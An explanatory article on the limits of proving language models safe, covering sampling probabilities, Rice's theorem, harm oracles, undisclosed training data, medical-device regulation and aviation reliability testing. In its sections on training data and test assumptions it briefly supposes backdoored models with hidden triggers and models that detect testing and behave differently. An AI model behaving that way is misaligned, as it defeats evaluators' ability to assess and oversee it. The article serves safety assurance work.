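# Can a language model be proved safe? Unbounded inputs and outputs, and training data no one can inspect

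## What proving safety would mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding assistants and a growing number of medical products. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text, and no one writes the resulting rules by hand.

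Proving a language model safe is difficult. An engineer who designs a bridge can list the loads and calculate whether the structure will carry them. A language model, by contrast, can accept and produce almost any text, and people outside the company that built it usually cannot see its training data. Whether anyone can prove it safe depends partly on how it works and partly on what "prove" means, since people use the word for several different things.

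### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model takes a text, called the prompt, and calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This calculation is a forward pass. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, stopping when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

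The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a paper on a tool for checking model outputs, write in essentially this form:

P(response | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and the model gives the first token "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 and the first token "Sure" a probability of 0.02. A tester who asks ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing ten refusals, and may well conclude that the model always refuses, even though one user in fifty, on average, gets an answer that begins with "Sure".

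Operators can sharpen or flatten the token probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as calculated. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same response, apart from small numerical effects. In the usual design, though, the last step of the calculation gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the operator cuts off the unlikely tokens, any response can in principle follow any prompt, so saying that a model will never give a particular response is a very strong claim.

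### The number of possible prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of English. A machine that had tested a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but even if only ten of the 100,000 tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts would remain. Each prompt can also lead to up to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses of the same length. In a conversation, every reply becomes part of the next prompt, and a model with tools also takes in web pages and program outputs that nobody chose in advance.

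Regulators face the same problem in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, published a discussion paper in 2024 titled *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, which does not have the force of guidance. The paper points out that these devices can take free text, whereas older software took structured data. A chatbot may have to suggest a diagnosis from a combination of symptoms and laboratory values that its developers never encountered, and it may give different outputs for the same input.

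Exhaustive testing was already impractical decades ago for systems with far fewer possible inputs than a language model. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and each multiplication took a few tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

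*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception to the remark. When a function has finitely many inputs and the tester tries every one, the tests amount to a proof. A model with a cap on prompt length meets the first condition, but it has far too many possible prompts to test them all. Dijkstra drew a more useful lesson, which is that a tester who treats a device as a black box can only sample its behavior and may miss whole classes of critical cases, so the tester needs to reason from the device's structure. For a conventional program, that means reading code that someone wrote to be read. Doing the same for a language model means reasoning about weights, which are produced by training rather than written by a person.

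### Theorem, confidence bound, assurance

In the strict sense, a proof of safety is a theorem about a model and a specification, which is a precise statement of what counts as safe behaviour. The proof starts from the model's weights, or from the software around them, and shows that the specification holds for every input in a stated set. Suppose an operator adds a few lines of code that delete every run of sixteen digits from a response before the user sees it. One can prove from that code alone that no prompt can make a run of sixteen digits, such as a card number, appear on the screen. The proof covers all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts without testing any of them, and it still holds if the operator changes the model. But it is narrow, because the model could spell out the card number in words.

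Without such a filter, a theorem would usually need a probability threshold, because almost every response has some tiny probability. A sampled model could satisfy the claim "No prompt yields a card number with a probability above one in a billion", which still covers every prompt.

A confidence bound limits how often a model is likely to fail, but doesn't rule failure out. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from last month's traffic, runs each one once and finds no card numbers in the outputs. If the true rate of leaks were one in a thousand, the tester would see no leaks only about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power 3,000). The tester can then state, with 95% confidence, that leaks are rarer than one in a thousand on traffic like this. Some prompts could still leak a card number every time, as long as such prompts were rare last month. An attacker who finds one could use it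 far more often than last month's users did. Even with ordinary traffic, a service that answers ten million prompts a day could leak nearly 10,000 card numbers a day without exceeding the bound.

Wadhwa and colleagues make both kinds of claim in the same work. For a single prompt, they calculate limits that are certain to contain the true probability of an acceptable response. They then sample many prompts and make a statement with 95% confidence about the wider collection the prompts came from, so the certainty applies only to the individual prompts.

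Assurance, which is looser than either, means justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Device law requires this kind of confidence, which the FDA paper describes as "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, with more control for devices that carry more risk. To meet such a standard, the maker of a program that summarises hospital notes might combine test results with a record of how the program was built, a rule that a doctor reads each summary, and a plan for catching errors after release. Engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. It can include theorems and confidence bounds and also address questions that neither can answer, such as whether tired doctors actually read the summaries, but much of it rests on judgement.

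### What Rice's theorem rules out

People who doubt that an AI system can be proved safe often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. Never performing a forbidden action is one such property. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

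Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a program with the instructions "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", where opening the safe is forbidden. The program is harmless exactly when its search for a solution never ends. A checker that always gave the right verdict on such programs could therefore tell whether any computation ever stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. For example, the program might look for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Watching the program run can reveal a violation, but however long it runs without one, this doesn't prove that it is harmless.

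This limit is real, but writers often overstate it. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, and leaves open whether a particular program can be proved safe. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. Even Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, grant that a single agent's safety might in principle be provable. They rule out a certification method that recognises every safe agent. Pérez-Acle does not claim that deployed systems fail, and his simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the problem comes from programs built to cause it and seldom from typical ones. Engineers can also choose to build only systems they know how to check.

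The theorem also concerns programs that can use unlimited memory and run forever, which a language model on its own cannot do. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) notes that a deterministic model that reads strings of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. If the model is fixed and its prompts and responses are both capped in length, there are finitely many cases, and a checker could in principle go through them all. This also holds when the model samples its responses at random, because the checker can add up probabilities over a finite list of responses.

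Undecidability returns when software gives the model an external memory it can read and write. Schuurmans connected such a memory to an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and showed that the combination could carry out any computation without changing the model's weights. A position paper, *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (2026), likewise attributes the extra power to the surrounding system, which decides what text the model sees at each step. This matters for agents, which are models that run code, keep files and act over many steps.

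Real agents have limits, and Franco and Gershenson show that these can make safety decidable. If the text in view, the size of stored values and the running time of each tool are all limited, a deterministic agent can pass through only finitely many situations, so it eventually stops or repeats one. A checker can then simulate the agent to determine whether it ever acts dangerously, given a workable test for whether a single action is dangerous. Removing any one of the limits makes the question undecidable again. Even with all of them in place, the question is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems in that class. Pérez-Acle similarly shows that, for programs with a time limit, any checker that is always right must run at least one program for nearly the whole limit.

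*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) addresses the objection that a real computer has finite memory, and calculates that a memory of M bits has 2ᴹ possible states. For eight gigabytes, that number has about nineteen billion digits. For a chatbot with capped inputs and outputs, then, the obstacle to a proof is the amount of computation that checking would take, rather than Rice's theorem. Checking is sometimes feasible, because a good argument can cover a huge number of cases at once, as it did for the digit filter. But someone first has to write down what the argument should prove.

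### Why "harmful" needs an oracle

The specification is easy to write for sixteen-digit numbers, but Wadhwa and colleagues say that there is "no complete formal specification" for harm, and that every evaluation therefore relies on a fixed oracle, a procedure that decides whether a given response is acceptable. An oracle can be a crude search for forbidden strings, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, or a second language model that acts as judge, as long as the same response always gets the same verdict.

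Part of the difficulty is missing context. A dose that suits a healthy adult may injure a patient with liver disease, but an oracle that takes only the response as input must return the same result for both. More context would help, but the harm may depend on unrecorded facts, such as an undiscovered fault in the server that will run the generated code. Individually harmless answers can also add up to a dangerous plan.

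People also disagree about what harm is. In Franco and Gershenson's example, Alice may call a program safe if it harms Bob but not her. Both of them may approve another program because neither can see what it does to Eve. The paper leaves danger undefined and assumes that some dangerous program is known.

Any proof about harmful responses is therefore relative to an oracle. If the oracle misses one harmful response in twenty, a proof that the model always satisfies the oracle can be correct and still cover responses that hurt people. When a model is called "provably safe", the first thing to check is which oracle the proof uses.

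### Training data that no one can inspect

Training data can be opaque in three ways, each with a different remedy. The simplest is secrecy, where the developer knows what went into the model but does not publish it, and the remedy is disclosure. Secrecy affects customers as much as critics. According to the FDA paper, manufacturers who build a medical device on another company's model may struggle to obtain details of its datasets or training method.

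It would not fix the problem of size. According to the same paper, developers often train these models on datasets so large that they cannot know everything in them, even when they have all the files.

Even training data that anyone can read does not reveal how the model will behave. Training combines the influence of all the documents into one set of weights. According to the FDA paper, an output on one subject can draw on material that has little to do with it, and a model can produce suitable outputs that may not have appeared explicitly in its training data. An auditor who approved every medical document in the data would therefore still not have vetted the model's medical answers. Likewise, the absence of a dangerous text from the data does not show that the model cannot produce one.

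How much it matters that no one can inspect the training data depends on the kind of proof. A theorem about a finished model does not require the data, because the weights and the sampling rule already fix the probability of every response. A confidence bound does not require the data either, but it relies on sampled prompts, which may miss behaviour the model learned from the data. For example, a random sample of ordinary prompts will hardly ever reveal a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Assurance is affected most, because it relies on the record of how the developer built the system. Medical-software rules call a component that lacks such a record "software of unknown provenance".

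## Medical chatbots and the rules for medical devices

Medical regulators have long dealt with software whose records are missing. They ask a manufacturer to say what its product is for, show that it is safe enough for that purpose, and keep checking that it is safe after it is sold.

In Hardian Health's *How to get ChatGPT regulatory approved as a medical device* (2023), Hugh Harvey and Mike Pogose worked through these steps for MedGPT, an imaginary product that uses a language model to suggest three possible diagnoses to a doctor during a consultation. Some of their account is out of date, but a manufacturer would still follow much the same steps.

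### Intended use

Device law starts from the intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of who may use a product, for what purpose and in which circumstances. The manufacturer of MedGPT intends it for qualified doctors who see adult outpatients with conditions that are not immediately life-threatening. It works from the doctor's prompts, the patient's record, a transcript of the consultation and a curated medical database. The manufacturer excludes emergency care, obstetrics and psychiatry, and tells doctors not to rely on the output for a formal diagnosis.

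The manufacturer's statement of intended use determines whether a product is a medical device. In the US, software that helps diagnose or treat disease generally counts as one, but some administrative and wellness software does not. The statement also limits what the manufacturer has to show. If MedGPT is intended only for adult outpatients, for example, nobody has to test it on newborns, but those adults can still describe their symptoms in any words they like.

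But a label does not stop a model from going beyond its stated use. The FDA's 2024 paper gives the example of an app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs. A generative version might recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice. A tool for summarising consultations might add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to demonstrate the limits of a device's use as well as state them. Hardian Health's design includes a module of if-then rules that rejects questions on excluded subjects. These rules can easily check the age in a patient's record, but they may miss a pregnancy that the doctor mentions in passing.

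Long conversations make a chatbot harder to assess. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering how to assess a chatbot that begins by giving a patient information and gradually starts telling the patient what to do. It is also considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes the chatbot any less directive.

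### Risk class and reasonable assurance

The intended use also determines a product's risk class, and so how much scrutiny it gets. Hardian Health expected the EU and the UK to put MedGPT in class IIa, a fairly low class, because it only informs a doctor's decision. A product that itself diagnosed patients in critical condition would fall into class III, the highest. Hardian Health thought a diagnostic system would probably be in the highest class in the US too, so it worded the intended use as decision support.

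Many US devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A generative device may not qualify, because the FDA's 2024 paper suggests that its new technology would probably raise different safety questions even if an older device has the same intended use. The manufacturer would then need the De Novo route, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices without a precedent, or full premarket approval if the risk is high.

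Whichever route a device takes to market, the legal standard is reasonable assurance, not proof, and the FDA weighs all the evidence, including evidence gathered after the device goes on sale. UK law likewise requires the benefits to outweigh the known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A device can therefore meet these standards even though it will sometimes give a wrong answer.

The FDA does not expect manufacturers to test every prompt. In its 2024 paper, the agency calls it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", and especially unfeasible when the developer does not disclose the model's parameters. Disclosure would help a manufacturer analyse the model, but it would not reduce the number of possible prompts. The FDA's 2026 paper does not appear to lower the standard for generative devices or create a separate one, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases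 Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Software of unknown provenance

MedGPT sends its questions to another company's language model. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, calls such a component "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers ready-made software not developed for medical devices, as well as older software without adequate development records. An undisclosed commercial model fits both descriptions, since its developer built it for general use and keeps its development records secret.

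Hardian Health saw this as a major hurdle. The model's developer could change it without warning or withdraw it, and MedGPT's manufacturer could not verify how the model was built. The consultancy concluded that regulators would not approve a system with a language model at its core until someone offered a model with the required documents.

IEC 62304 allows software of unknown provenance (SOUP) and does not require the manufacturer to reconstruct how it was developed, so that conclusion was too strong. The manufacturer has to specify what the component must do, record its exact version, review any published list of relevant faults, work out how a failure could hurt a patient, and assess updates. Devices that run on commercial operating systems already rely on this approach. The FDA treats off-the-shelf software similarly, holding the device manufacturer responsible for safety even though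 the manufacturer does not control how the component is developed.

MedGPT's manufacturer could, without the training data, buy access to a fixed version of the model, repeat its tests before any change, restrict answers to approved sources and leave the decision to a doctor. But testing whether a model suggests sensible diagnoses is much harder than testing whether an operating system opens a file, and no developer can supply a complete list of a language model's faults. Without records of how the model was built, the manufacturer relies more on tests of the finished device and the safeguards around it.

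The FDA said in a 2024 paper that reviewers may need details of a model's architecture, training methods and datasets, although developers themselves "typically cannot know everything" in those datasets. In 2026 it proposed a voluntary "master file", in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information that device manufacturers could cite with permission. A lawyer quoted by the trade publication MedTech Dive compared this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA, but not the drug company, what is in the capsule. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety independently. A master file would therefore address only the secrecy of the training data.

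### Clinical evidence

Next, the manufacturer has to show that MedGPT works for patients. Hardian Health proposed a clinical investigation to test whether MedGPT's suggestions are at least as good as doctors'. An independent panel would vet the cases, and experts, acting as the oracle, would agree on acceptable answers. Ideally the manufacturer would not change the system during the study. The study, which Hardian Health called "the mother of clinical investigations", would need cases covering an almost unlimited number of combinations of patients and conditions.

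A manufacturer might want a second language model to grade the first one's output, since experts are expensive. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tried this with Philips Healthcare, as described in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The second model's scores for summaries of scans agreed reasonably well with those of human radiologists, but it tended to confuse omissions with fabrications, which the radiologists scored separately. The MHRA also warned that one model might reinforce another's errors instead of catching them.

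The FDA is considering assessing AI devices in a way inspired by how doctors qualify. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that a device would first have to meet set benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings. However, a good benchmark score is weaker evidence about untested questions than a good exam result is for a doctor. A doctor who can diagnose a difficult case will usually recognise it when it is described in slightly different words, but the FDA's 2024 paper notes that small changes in phrasing can alter a model's response.

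### Hallucinations in the UK tests

The MHRA ran the AI Airlock pilot from May 2024 to March 2025 to find out where its rules fit AI devices badly. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products with the regulator. Forty companies or products applied, and four completed the full pilot.

SmartGuideline, made by AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a library of approved documents and the model writes an answer from them. The library includes material from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines, and part of a national drug reference. If the system can't find the information, it is supposed to decline to answer.

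AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with OpenAI's GPT-4o. UK doctors received questions based on the guidelines or the drug reference and used one of the two systems without knowing which. Reviewers checked the answers by hand for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and omissions (failures to answer).

| Version tested | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
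| Early | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Revised | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Revised | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early figures are uncertain. In the report on hallucinations, the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives the number of SmartGuideline tests as 333 instead of 413, which raises the omission rate to 10.5%.

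The revised version did much better than the baseline. But the questions came from the same kind of material that SmartGuideline searches, so the test is weak evidence of how it handles questions its library can't answer. Zero errors in 436 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. The answers still depended on how a question was worded. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

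People in the pilot disagreed about how much omissions matter. The programme report rated them low risk, on the grounds that a doctor who gets no answer has no false information to act on. Some workshop participants thought that missing information could be as harmful as false information. A doctor who reads that the system has insufficient information might reasonably assume that no guidance exists.

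AutoMedica also asked SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each, with the model set to always choose the most likely next word. The answers varied mainly in wording, and two measures of similarity in meaning averaged 94% and 97%. This is encouraging, but averages can hide a dangerous difference, since an answer that recommends 10 mg of a drug may be almost identical as text to one that recommends 100 mg. A system can also repeat the same mistake every time.

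### Explanations as a safeguard

A doctor who can see why a system made a suggestion is more likely to spot an error. But UK device regulations do not mention explainability, and the MHRA found little guidance on how much explanation is enough. The agency explored the question with OncoFlow, a tool that extracts facts from cancer patients' records and matches them to treatment guidelines.

A March 2025 workshop, described in the explainability volume of the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, considered three ways to explain the tool's suggestions. The company could publish a plain-language statement of how the system works, show the steps from a patient's data to each recommendation, or use a technique called SHAP to calculate how much particular words in a clinical report affected what the system extracted. Participants found the displayed steps a useful starting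 point, as long as they made missing data clear, and wanted doctors to be able to open further detail when needed.

They also had doubts about explainability. Earlier MHRA work had found that explanation methods often add another layer of interpretation without revealing how the model works. A list of steps can help a doctor catch errors by checking whether a recommendation follows from the guideline, but it does not establish that the model will behave the same way for the next patient. Too much detail can also overwhelm users. Existing guidance allows opaque systems if the manufacturer justifies the lack of a full explanation and adds other safeguards.

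### Whether a narrow use solves the problem

The legal scholars Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the general capability of language models undermines risk management under EU device law. To manage risk, a manufacturer has to know what a device is for, so that it can list the foreseeable ways the device could cause harm and reduce each risk. A model that can talk about almost anything creates hazards that have little to do with its stated purpose.

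Participants in the Airlock workshop on hallucinations identified a version of this problem, which they called "function creep" and saw as a gap in the rules. A model may answer from its general training instead of its approved sources. This is harder to notice when the answer is true, but the manufacturer still has no evidence of how well the model performs outside those sources.

The reply is that a manufacturer can gather evidence for a narrow use. It can't collect representative cases for all medical questions, but it can for questions about NICE guidelines, with doctors who know what a correct answer looks like. It can also build the product to refuse other questions, as SmartGuideline's developers tried to do.

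This reply works only as far as the software enforces the limits. If MedGPT's label excludes pregnant patients but the model still suggests diagnoses for them, the clinical study doesn't cover everything doctors can use the product for. Strict limits also have a drawback, as SmartGuideline's early omissions show. A narrow intended use therefore answers part of the objection, but the manufacturer still needs evidence that the system detects out-of-scope questions.

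### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers must keep monitoring a device after it goes on the market. Hardian Health imagined that for MedGPT this could mean auditing billions of pairs of inputs and outputs. The FDA can make monitoring a condition for some devices, and its 2024 paper treats monitoring as especially important for generative devices because tests before sale cover so little. In 2026 the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Patients would then use a device while some of the evidence about its safety was still being collected.

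Monitoring a device after sale only works if someone notices its errors. Workshop participants suggested setting an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and tracking it after sale, but warned that even experienced reviewers miss hallucinations. The MHRA found that doctors and manufacturers underuse its reporting schemes. A low number of complaints could therefore mean that a device works well or that nobody is catching its mistakes.

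Monitoring can also reveal problems in how people use a device, which a test of the model alone would not find. FAMOS, another Airlock project, used a dashboard to track AI tools in use at two hospital sites, where the team reviewed 180 reports. At one site, the team found that staff relied too heavily on the AI, partly because they were tired and short of time.

Updates are another reason to keep checking. In 2023 Hardian Health warned that the rules had no settled way to handle continual changes to AI software. The US has since formalised predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes for the FDA to review in advance. Such a plan is harder to write if another company decides when the model changes. In its 2026 paper, the FDA asks how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to these changes.

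In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups argued that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

### What regulators have authorised by late 2026

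It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised a medical device that uses a language model. After the August 2026 paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Yet in June, UpDoc (2026) had announced that the FDA had cleared its software, which it called the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models.

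The two statements may define a generative device differently. In its 2024 paper, the FDA counted a device as generative only if generative AI was integral to its output or function. UpDoc says its system can adjust a diabetic patient's insulin within limits approved by a doctor. If conventional software calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation, the FDA might not count the product as generative. This is a guess, and until the FDA explains the difference, UpDoc's announcement is weak evidence that a language model has passed review as the core of a device.

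The FDA has given a few generative tools "breakthrough" status, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, but this status does not authorise their sale. A pilot called TEMPO lets some companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

In the EU, companies called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class. The maker of Prof. Valmed, a German assistant for doctors built on a language model, says its product has a CE mark in class IIb. That would contradict Hardian Health's prediction that regulators would have to wait for a fully documented model. But EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so outsiders can learn little from the certificate alone about the evidence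 behind it.

MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview, even though many people ask them about their health. In one study it cites, nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health. The FDA eased its oversight of digital health products in January 2026, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

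As a result, a company that sells MedGPT to doctors for a limited set of adult patients would need clinical evidence, while a general chatbot can discuss the same symptoms with anyone. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", as companies choose administrative and other uses that don't trigger device rules. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

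## Flight-control software and the limits of testing

Medical-device law sets no single limit on how often a device may fail, but in aviation, a failure that could bring down an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even if a critical system meets this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in that system over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems.

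Testing alone can't show that flight-control software meets this target, because the tests would take far too long. Littlewood and Strigini reached that conclusion in 1993, as did NASA researchers Butler and Finelli in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

### The rule of three

Software doesn't wear out. A program that mishandles a situation will mishandle it every time. But these situations arise unpredictably, so Butler and Finelli treat the failures as random. If the program fails on any one trial with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ.

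Now suppose a tester has run n trials and seen no failures. To find the 95% upper bound on p, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It explains why 3,000 prompts without a card-number leak supported a claim of fewer than one leak per thousand prompts.

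If each flight hour counts as a trial, establishing a bound of one in a billion on the chance of failure takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one system. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

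### Debugging and backup versions

Testers usually fix the faults they find, so a program's failure rate falls as testing goes on. Butler and Finelli extended this trend using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. To meet its target, a flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than three inputs in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). On the fitted trend, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

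Testing finds the easy faults first and leaves those that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another approach is for separate teams to write three versions of a program and for the versions to vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence in the 1980s with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Voting can still improve reliability, but showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as before. The MHRA has raised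 the same problem with language models, warning that one might reinforce another's errors.

### What a clean test should make an observer believe

A confidence bound does not give the probability that the system will work tomorrow. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test results. They described the starting beliefs with two numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a gamma distribution. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

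R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

An observer with no idea of the failure rate might treat all rates as equally likely, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0 and reduces the formula to t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer should put the chance of another 1,000 at one in two, and the chance of another million at about one in a thousand. The software would have to run for a billion hours without failure before the observer could give even odds on a billion more.

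An observer who starts out more confident will end up more confident, but the test adds little to that confidence. In one of the paper's examples, an observer sees the system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and then gives even odds that it will last a million hours. That observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test.

Even if a development method has produced an ultra-reliable system ten times out of ten, that record isn't enough to justify such confidence. The same kind of reasoning gives a chance of 11/12 that the next system will be ultra-reliable, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, since projects differ and few developers had measured how often their methods succeeded.

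### Thirty million clean conversations

The natural trial for a chatbot is a conversation. The rule of three gives the number of test conversations without harmful output needed to support each claim, and the number of harmful conversations the claim would still allow.

| Claimed rate of harmful conversations | Clean tests needed | Still allowed in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
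| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A large developer could run thirty million conversations, because copies of a model can work in parallel. Butler and Finelli recognised that some systems are easier to test than an aircraft. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try ten a second, their million-year wait would fall to about 16 months.

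They also warned that someone has to decide whether each answer is right, which may take longer than producing it. A person who read one conversation a minute would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, to read 30 million. The developer would have to use an automated judge, known as an oracle. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheaper computing let engineers simulate very long tests, but that they then had to worry more about whether the test equipment and the oracle were trustworthy. An oracle that misses half of all harmful conversations at random doubles the number of tests needed, but if it always misses one kind of harm, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

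Even with a perfect oracle, the failures in the last column of the table remain. To show that fewer than one failure is likely over some period of use, a developer generally has to run about three times as many tests as there will be uses.

### Three assumptions behind the bound

The trials have to be independent. If a developer writes 1,000 scenarios and has software reword each one 30,000 times, the result is 30 million conversations but far fewer independent trials. A model that gives dangerous advice only in some other scenario would pass them all.

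The trials also have to come from real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A chatbot's environment is whatever its users type, which changes with the news, new customers and attempts to break it. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also behave differently in the test. Any claim about rarer failures or heavier use than the test covered needs a forecast, which requires further assumptions.

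Finally, the system has to stay the same. If the 20-millionth conversation goes wrong and the developer retrains the model, the count of clean conversations restarts at zero. Littlewood and Strigini reject carrying over earlier results for safety-critical software, even after a small fix, because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards. Chatbot developers also change the instructions, search tools and filters around a model, and a strict tester would start again after each change.

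### How aviation certifies software anyway

Airliners have flown with critical software for decades, so regulators evidently found another way to approve it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same standard as ED-12C. The standard sets no failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote an earlier edition, whose drafters looked for a way to estimate the chance of remaining errors and found none they could trust. The one-in-a-billion target officially excluded software faults.

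DO-178C prescribes how carefully engineers must build and check flight-control software. They assign each program a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels require more checks, and most of those checks assume that a person designed the program.

Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that help an aircraft slow down after landing. A software requirement might be that they open only when the wheels carry weight and the throttles are at idle. Engineers break such requirements into smaller ones until a programmer can turn each into code, and a reviewer can trace any piece of code back to its requirement. Developers must then show through testing that the software satisfies each requirement, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

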